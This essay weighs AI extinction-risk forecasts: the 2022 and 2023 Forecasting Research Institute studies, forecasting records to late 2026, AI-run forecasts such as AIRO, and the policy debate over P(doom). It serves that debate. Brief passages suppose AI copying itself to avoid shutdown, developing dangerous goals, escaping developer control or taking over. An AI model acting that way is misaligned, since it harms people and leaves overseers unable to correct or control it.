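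## Does a good forecasting record show whom to believe?

When two people argue for very different probabilities, we might ask which of them has forecast better in the past. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants made forecasts for the next few years as well as for 2050 and 2100. Once the early questions had answers, the Institute could check whether participants' accuracy on them was related to their views about human extinction.

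### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Participants first worked alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each mixed team read and responded to another team's arguments.

The organisers gave prizes for good written explanations. They could not wait for the outcomes of questions about dates after 2030, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Rose Hadshar and the Institute report the median forecasts for AI.

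| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The groups disagreed most about the near future, for which the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at one in a million. Answers that small may depend on whether people write percentages or odds, as the Institute's experiment on the public showed.

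Participants with low estimates doubted that anything could kill everybody. They argued that millions of people live in remote places, where an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and that people would defend themselves. Those with high estimates replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or technology nobody has invented yet, and that it might need to succeed only once.

They also disagreed about how soon powerful AI would arrive, but this explains only a small part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, exists by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, up from 0.225% without the assumption. The experts gave 6%, up from 2%, which was still six times the superforecasters' estimate. Under the same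 assumption, the figures for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%, so some of the remaining disagreement was about how long a disaster would take.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risks than the rest. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median probability of extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, it was 0.24%. This pattern could arise even if the low estimates are wrong. Superforecasters were no better than experts at predicting what experts would say. They scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were, which lowered their scores whether or not they were right about AI.

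Four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if participants were carefully updating on evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk that events would prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. But the same pattern follows from the believers' own theory, since someone who expects disaster only once AI surpasses people should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

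### Why 22 people could not agree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people in April and May 2023. For eight weeks, 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, exchanged arguments with 11 who were worried about it. The worried participants were experts found through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

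At the start, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.10%, and the worried group's was 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who had changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the discussion.

Misunderstanding explains little of this, since each group could summarise the other's case well. (One reader did notice that the sceptics' summary omitted the point the worried group had put first, that survival requires many things to go right.)

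Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of the disagreement either. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being switched off. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close the gap by only about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

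An invented example shows why answering one question does so little to resolve the disagreement. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20% and thinks METR has an even chance of finding this ability. They would move to 25% if it did and 15% if it didn't. A sceptic at 0.12% thinks the finding has a 1% chance and would move to 1% if it came. If METR finds nothing, the gap narrows from about 20 percentage points to 15, almost entirely because the worried person has moved. If METR does find the ability, both become more worried and the gap grows to 24 points. The ratio of their odds falls from about 208 to 33, but that is still a very large disagreement.

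Both groups expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. They disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

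The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. So the sceptics' 0.12% did not mean they thought AI was harmless, and many of them considered even that figure worryingly high.

Much of the disagreement was about reference classes. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. One reader of the Institute's summary suggested that this trust came from the position they were defending, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever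 the reason for making them.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AI specialists with similar training and the same data, working in the same organisations, also often reach very different conclusions about the risk.

### The first 38 answers

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The educated members of the public did much worse. Their average score would have put them at about the third percentile of participants.

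On AI, though, the experts had done better. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
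| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' on each question and multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour, if the questions are independent. They are not, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have done badly on all four. The results may therefore be little more evidence than a single surprise, or a factor of about three. The experts did not do well either, having given less than one chance in ten to an olympiad gold that came within three years.

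Specialists may also just expect a lot from their own field, which makes them look insightful when it booms. In two forecasts about climate technology, both experts and superforecasters were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

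Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat on those.

A record built on such questions makes people who give low probabilities to rare events look better than they are. Suppose a tournament covers 20 possible disasters, all independent, each with a true chance of 2%. One forecaster correctly gives each of them 2%, and another gives each 0.1%. There is a 67% chance that none of the disasters happens, and if none does, the second forecaster gets the better score under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, despite being wrong by a factor of 20. Always predicting "no change", which amounts to giving each disaster 0%, would score better still.

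The Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Skill and beliefs about risk could still be related, because a correlation below about 0.15 would be hard to tell from zero even with all 169 participants. Scores on 38 questions are also a rough measure of skill, especially since people could score well on many of them by expecting nothing to happen. Still, these results don't support claims that the best forecasters think the risk is small or large.

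One of the next tests is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09, because the two groups gave that outcome similar chances, 99% and 91%.

### The record up to late 2026

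Forecasters were underestimating AI progress well before the surprising results of the 2022 tournament. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in an earlier tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had expected too little progress on AI benchmarks but too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored more recent forecasts, including his own. He has a stake in the conclusion because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But several of his forecasts were also much too low, although he was more optimistic than most.

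| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

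According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment so far.

AI researchers and forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution found by AI to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander,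 2026) reports that only a few months beforehand, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of it happening in 2026 at 5%.

A single event that happens after a 5% forecast proves little, but forecasters had made similar mistakes about AI for years, nearly always in the same direction.

But a forecast can also be low because of the rules for settling the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave only a 2% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, but 40% by 2030. A problem counted as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had accepted the solution, and Clay waits at least two years after publication to do so. Mayland's 2% will probably score very well, even though OpenAI published its solution before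 the deadline. Alexander doesn't say whether the 5% forecast came with a similar rule.

For 2030, where the rule mattered less, Mayland's forecast of 40% was twice the median of both experts and superforecasters. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away, and much of Mayland's forecast depended on how seriously he took that remark.

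Some people did expect too much of AI in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* lists two whose forecasts were wrong. One gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and the other offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by year's end.

People who were worried about AI also have a fairly good record on short-range questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of AI research tasks. They overestimated the score on one programming test (88% forecast, 81% actual) and underestimated the score on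 a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

Most of these people had heard of the survey through AI Digest, which ran it, from its posts on X and its monthly newsletter. They probably followed the field closely, so their success may reflect knowledge that many sceptics share. Within the group, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

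### From faster progress to greater danger

If forecasters underestimated AI progress, they may have underestimated its danger too. Their conditional forecasts support this to some extent. The superforecasters of 2022 more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk when they assumed AGI by 2070, and the LEAP experts gave higher risks for rapid progress than for slow progress. A superforecaster who now considers AGI by 2070 nearly certain should therefore raise their estimate from about 0.2% to about 1%. The figure should perhaps be higher if AGI arrives in the next few years, because society would have less time to prepare. But having underestimated the speed of AI progress doesn't justify raising the superforecasters' estimate to the experts' 6%, let alone to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 99.5%.

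Biology provides more direct evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters estimated the danger from language models that can help people make biological weapons. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of ability, such as matching teams of experts on a test of virology lab problems. According to Epoch AI, specialists and superforecasters had drastically underestimated how much AI could help. Even Epoch's worried forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, which it did.

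Forecasters have therefore underestimated some dangerous abilities as well as test scores. But an ability does harm only if someone uses it and is not stopped. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the specialists thought two kinds of safeguard could bring the risk of an epidemic nearly back to its original level. These were keeping the most capable models under their developers' control, with protection against misuse, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

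A sceptic's estimate may also never have depended on slow progress. The sceptics of 2023 already thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100. They doubted that AI would develop dangerous goals or could kill everyone, and they expected society to react. Scores on mathematics tests don't bear directly on any of these judgments. Joseph Carlsmith's original overall estimate would rise only from 5% to 8% if it were certain that very capable AI is possible by 2070.

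Forecasts about society have also gone differently from forecasts about technology. Epoch's participants expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. Sceptics can add that AI has had little effect on employment or output, as most forecasters expected. This is only mildly reassuring, because an AI system could become dangerous before it visibly affected national statistics.

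Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found a similar split between technology and politics in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, followed by AI agents. He wrongly predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided by ideology. *AI 2027*, which he later co-wrote, has been roughly right about technology so far, but it wrongly predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories together by mid-2026. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly decide how AI turns out, and that extrapolating trends is a poor way to predict politics. Kokotajlo's success with technology is therefore a reason to listen to him about what AI will be able to do, but a much weaker reason to trust him on whether governments will control it.

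### Can AI forecasters settle the dispute?

If neither superforecasters nor AI experts have a record that settles whom to believe, AI forecasts might help decide between them. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability. Two months later, the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). AIRO uses four of the most capable models, and each searches the web, reads sources and gives a probability with its reasons. The Institute publishes the median of the four probabilities and repeats the process every week.

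Kauk's study of 241 models looks similar but asked about a different event.

| | AIRO, September 2026 | Kauk, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Deadline | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | None |
| Models | 4 | 241, from 33 developers |
| Web searches | Yes | No |
| Median | 0.47%, 6% or 12.3% | 10% |

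The 12.3% and the 10% are close, but because the events differ, neither figure supports the other.

AIRO's medians for 2050 and 2100 are well above the LEAP experts' 2% and 5%, but they don't show how much the four models disagreed. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the lowest figure, 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%. The other two must each have given at least 4.5%, because their average is the 6% median and neither exceeded 7.5%. Opus 5 was therefore alone in giving a much lower figure, although all four models could search the same web.

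Kauk's models agreed more closely, but their 241 answers probably reflect the same published estimates, so they may be little more informative than a few independent ones. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' estimates, as one would expect if they were mostly repeating a familiar figure. It widened the range they gave as plausible, mainly upward.

More expensive models gave higher risk estimates. Kauk calculates that a typical model's estimate rises from 7.0% to 13.2% between the cheapest and the most expensive. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so their higher estimates may be more accurate. The higher estimates may also reflect more of what worried people have written, and Kauk's data can't separate these explanations.

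AIRO has a similar problem, because its models search for evidence on a web full of other people's estimates. The Institute's own announcement makes the common mistake of presenting Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction. A model that retrieves the announcement could use that error as evidence.

Like the superforecasters' record, the models' good record comes mostly from ordinary questions with quick answers. Alexander reports that the best AI forecasters, like the best human ones, have underestimated AI progress every year. About a year before he wrote, the Institute had found that models did much worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Estimates of AI risk depend on such questions, for example how likely a disaster is if somebody builds superintelligence. The Institute is now testing this skill with a strategy game, because researchers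 can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

AIRO also forecasts smaller disasters, such as AI-related incidents that together cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Those forecasts will give the models a record on AI harms much sooner than the forecasts for 2100 will. But if few such incidents happen, the model that gave the lowest probabilities will again score best.

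## Should such probabilities guide policy at all?

A government deciding whether to restrict AI can't wait until 2100 to find out who forecast well. It has to use the probabilities it has or set them aside. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for setting them aside. They object to officials limiting what people may do because of a number that nobody can justify, but not to forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise or as a guide for private companies.

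### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A government that stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download takes something away from people who would have benefited, so it owes them reasons. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because nobody has to accept the bet. In their view, a probability can support such a restriction only if it comes with a justification that could persuade a sceptic. They consider three kinds of justification: past frequencies, a theory and the forecaster's own judgment.

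Car insurers rely on past frequencies, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as comparable. Political events are harder to classify. In 2015 a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI extinction, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

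A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and government decisions, and no comparable theory covers those. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Even if they are right, we still wouldn't know whether people would keep control of such an AI.

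These probabilities rest on judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the published chart. The forecasters' written reasons contained stories rather than quantitative models. In one story, an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally kill everyone.

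A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone's estimates of tiny risks are reliable, because ordinary scores barely penalise exaggerating them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who always states the true probability with one who does the same except that they never go below 1%. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. But those questions would have to be about events such as lightning strikes and shipwrecks, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to AI.

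Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic rule heavily penalizes mistaken forecasts near zero, which gives an unsure forecaster a reason to report a figure from the upper part of their range. This last point is weaker, because the rule rewards people for reporting the average of the values they consider possible, which is also the right figure for a decision. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should prepare for a risk of about 5%.

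If officials multiply even a 1% risk of extinction by the billions of lives at stake, they can justify almost any measure, including a complete halt to AI development. People who also count everyone who might ever be born can justify drastic action at far lower probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. They recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

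### The replies

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected the reference classes and analogies that people have proposed for a disaster caused by superhuman AI, while accepting that such AI is "in a real sense unprecedented". Governments already have to judge risks with poor reference classes, such as whether a conventional war will turn nuclear, but this shows only that officials sometimes have to guess. The reference classes for AI extinction still give frequencies from almost zero to almost one.

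The point about theory is harder to answer. Joseph Carlsmith's six steps help people see where they disagree, but people still need a way to choose a probability for each step. Assigning 50% whenever one has no idea doesn't solve this, because the total then depends on how one divides up the problem. *What are the odds?* (2025) finds this fault in a model with four layers of protection, where giving each layer a 50% chance of failing produces a 6.25% risk even though the layers overlap.

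Defenders of forecasting have a better case on judgment, arguing that a number exposes assumptions that words can hide. A sceptic might put the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She might also see a 1% chance that AI will help someone shut down a national power grid, and say she would raise her extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures contradict each other, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. If she had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried", the contradiction would have been hard to notice, perhaps even for her.

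Giving numerical probabilities also makes people accountable and shows when opinion is changing. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some news outlets were still publishing articles saying it would not. The invasion began on 24 February. That question had an answer within weeks, as many questions about AI's abilities do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind. They agree that success in predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones, but deny that it is evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

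A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to choose a policy, and its choice will make sense only if the risk is within a certain range. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments themselves when they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. When Lina Khan called her 15% estimate optimistic, they remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call optimistic, which suggests a threshold near 0.015%. But if the evidence is too unreliable for anyone to estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low or that it is high, and it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor know that restrictions are unnecessary.

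They answer that the burden of proof is on whoever uses an estimate to argue for limits on freedom. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because people are using high estimates to argue for such limits. They say they would examine a low estimate just as critically if someone used it to demand restrictions.

This principle is reasonable, but it assumes that building the technology is the default and stopping it is the intervention. People who fear extinction think the companies are imposing the technology on everyone else without their consent. Both sides have used aliens as an analogy. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone would take seriously an unexplained estimate of an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Their critics ask what governments should do if they received reliable news that aliens would arrive in twenty years, but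 knew nothing about what the aliens wanted. Nobody could calculate that danger either, but doing nothing would be absurd. AI resembles the second case in one respect, since companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence. The two sides disagree about whether it would be dangerous.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have written since

Narayanan and Kapoor made a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The essay treats AI as a powerful technology like electricity rather than as a new species, and it does not try to put probabilities on the risks. According to Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay again contrasts AI risk estimates with the data insurers use to set prices. It recommends reducing the uncertainty through research and building resilience, society's ability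 to withstand and recover from harm. In a follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warned policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction".

In 2026 they said more about which policies need special justification. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* describes three features that make a policy extraordinary: it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger the case for it must be. This is less absolute than their 2024 position that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. They now say precaution is sometimes warranted, call chip export controls a modest measure, and think testing models before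 release could give defenders time to prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor also take the automation of AI research, one of the main routes to disaster, more seriously than their critics might expect. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to measure how close it is to automating this research, so that people get early warning. These measurements could provide some of the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing in 2024.

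### What does a one-off probability mean?

Some people object that it makes no sense to give a probability to something that can happen only once. Whether they are right depends on what a probability is. On the frequency account, a probability is how often something happens in a long series of similar cases. A die has a one-in-six chance of landing on four because about a sixth of throws do. There is no series of human histories in which to count how often AI kills everyone, so "a 10% chance of extinction" has no clear meaning on this account.

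On the other main account, a probability is a credence, or degree of belief, which is usually explained through bets. Someone with a credence of 60% that it will rain tomorrow should be willing to pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. If he also has a credence of 60% that it won't rain, his credences are inconsistent. He will pay $1.20 for a ticket on each outcome, and since only one of them can pay out, he will lose 20 cents whether or not it rains.

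Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that people can compare the event with familiar ones, such as throws of a die. When Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, he means he thinks it is more likely than drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten.

The degree-of-belief account makes sense of P(doom), but as the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out, it requires only that a person's credences be consistent with one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 99.5% and a sceptic's 0.01% both meet that requirement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one can give probabilities to unique events, but they object that there is too little evidence for these particular probabilities.

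A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A coin that has landed heads in half of 10,000 throws and a bent coin that nobody has ever thrown may both get a credence of 50% for heads. Ten heads in a row would barely change the first credence but should greatly raise the second. Some philosophers and risk analysts therefore propose stating a range when there is little evidence. The range might be 49% to 51% for the well-tested coin and 20% to 80% for the bent one.

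### Deciding with a range

Suppose a government thinks the risk of extinction from AI is between 0.1% and 20%, roughly the final median estimates of the sceptical and worried participants in 2023. It values each of the 8 billion people now alive at $1 million and ignores future generations, so extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. It is considering three measures, whose costs and effects are made up for this example.

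| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Benefit if the risk is 0.1% | Benefit if the risk is 20% | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of new models | $10 billion | 1% | $80 billion | $16 trillion | 0.0125% |
| Long halt to AI development | $100 trillion | 50% | $4 trillion | $800 trillion | 2.5% |
| Licence for every chatbot user | $10 trillion | 0.1% | $8 billion | $1.6 trillion | Never |

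The government should pay for the testing and reject the licences, wherever in the range the true risk lies. To decide about the halt, it needs a better estimate, but only one good enough to show whether the risk is above or below 2.5%.

Choosing the range still requires judgment. At a probability of 0.01%, the testing would bring a benefit of only $8 billion, slightly less than its cost. A range that includes every expert's estimate, from 0.01% to 99.5%, would therefore also fail to settle whether the testing is worthwhile. Someone has to exclude the most extreme estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor can ask what justifies excluding them.

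The value placed on the future matters just as much. If extinction counted as a thousand times worse because it would prevent all later generations, the halt would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.0025%, and even the licences would be worthwhile above 0.125%. Narayanan and Kapoor had this danger in mind when they mentioned Pascal.

The table also assumes that the government knows how much each measure would reduce the risk. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. He can argue this while being very unsure of the probability itself, but he needs to know the size of the reduction. People who agree about the risk can still disagree about a policy if they expect it to have different effects. For example, if a halt moved AI development to less careful countries, it might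 increase the danger, and a high P(doom) would then be a reason to oppose it.

A forecast may also already account for the policy it is meant to inform. If forecasters give a low probability because they expect governments to act in time, officials would be wrong to use it as a reason not to act. For asteroids, scientists can easily calculate the risk assuming nobody tries to deflect one. For AI, it is much less clear what "doing nothing" would mean, because companies have commercial reasons to make their systems controllable anyway.

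Some analysts avoid forecasting the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of disaster a well-meaning planner should accept in return for faster economic growth. The last column of the table lists the answer to a similar question for each measure. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but says analysts can ask experts for things other than probabilities.

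*Dark Speculation* (2025) reproduces a question that the American government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program put to insurers in 2024. It asked how much they would lose if a bomb contaminated a particular part of Atlanta, but not how likely that was. Officials could ask similar questions about AI disasters to find out who is unprepared, but the answers would not tell them how much to spend on preventing such disasters.

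### The dispute after Hubinger's post

Hubinger's post in September 2026 brought the argument about such numbers to a much larger public. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) complained that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic assume it is an expert's measurement. Epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks during the Covid pandemic, but AI extinction has no precedent to study. Gold does not object to warnings without numbers.

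This advice leaves readers unable to tell how far Gold and Hubinger disagree, because Gold also believes AI poses "serious risks", and without a number those words could mean 0.1% or 50%. Gold also points out that Hubinger left college only in 2019, but inexperience can't be the main problem, since Geoffrey Hinton has studied neural networks for decades and gives a similar figure.

Two articles published on 16 September questioned how such probabilities affect public debate. Shendruk argued that they draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing, citing a database of more than 1,600 incidents. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, argued that company leaders quote a risk of catastrophe and then use it to explain why they should build the technology rather than somebody less careful. Wright also quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who had accused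 the industry of "doom trolling", and an Anthropic researcher who replied that the staff really are scared. Both could be right, since a sincere fear can also be good publicity, but neither claim helps us judge whether 10% is too high.

The same article shows how easily people can misread these figures. It mentions that Hubinger had earlier put the chance of "existential risk from AI" at around 80%. That estimate may be compatible with "over 10%", because an existential catastrophe can leave people alive and "over 10%" sets no upper limit. A reader who misses this might conclude that he has become much more optimistic.

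Some of the people whose estimates are quoted most widely distrust them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks the risk is above zero but says he has "never known how to put an exact number on p(doom)". Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Hinton's remarks are consistent if he means that 10% lies within a wide range of defensible answers.

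Harford, an economist and columnist, asks why people want such forecasts. Some forecasts are small talk, and others attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the predictions that had come true. Forecasts can also help people make decisions, but an accurate number may not be enough. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

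An accurate P(doom) could fail in the same way. A government that knew the risk was exactly 10% would still not know whether to worry most about a stolen model, an engineered virus or a system that its own developers could not control, and each needs a different defence. Harford is more positive about forecasts of smaller AI disasters, which people can check. He doubts that the "ritual exchange" of P(doom) estimates is a good way to start a conversation about regulation.

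People who like to ask for a P(doom) say the answer quickly shows whether someone thinks disaster is very unlikely, a real possibility or almost certain, and that this explains much of what the person wants governments to do. For that purpose, 10% and 20% are practically the same answer, and Yudkowsky's 99.5% is no more informative than "almost certainly".

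## How can an outsider weigh conflicting extreme estimates?

Most people can't judge for themselves whether Eliezer Yudkowsky or Yann LeCun has the better argument about AI, so they have to rely on other people's probabilities, which range from below 0.01% to above 95%. One way to start is to compare the position of today's AI experts with that of an earlier group of experts who expected catastrophe.

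### The Cold War as a reference class

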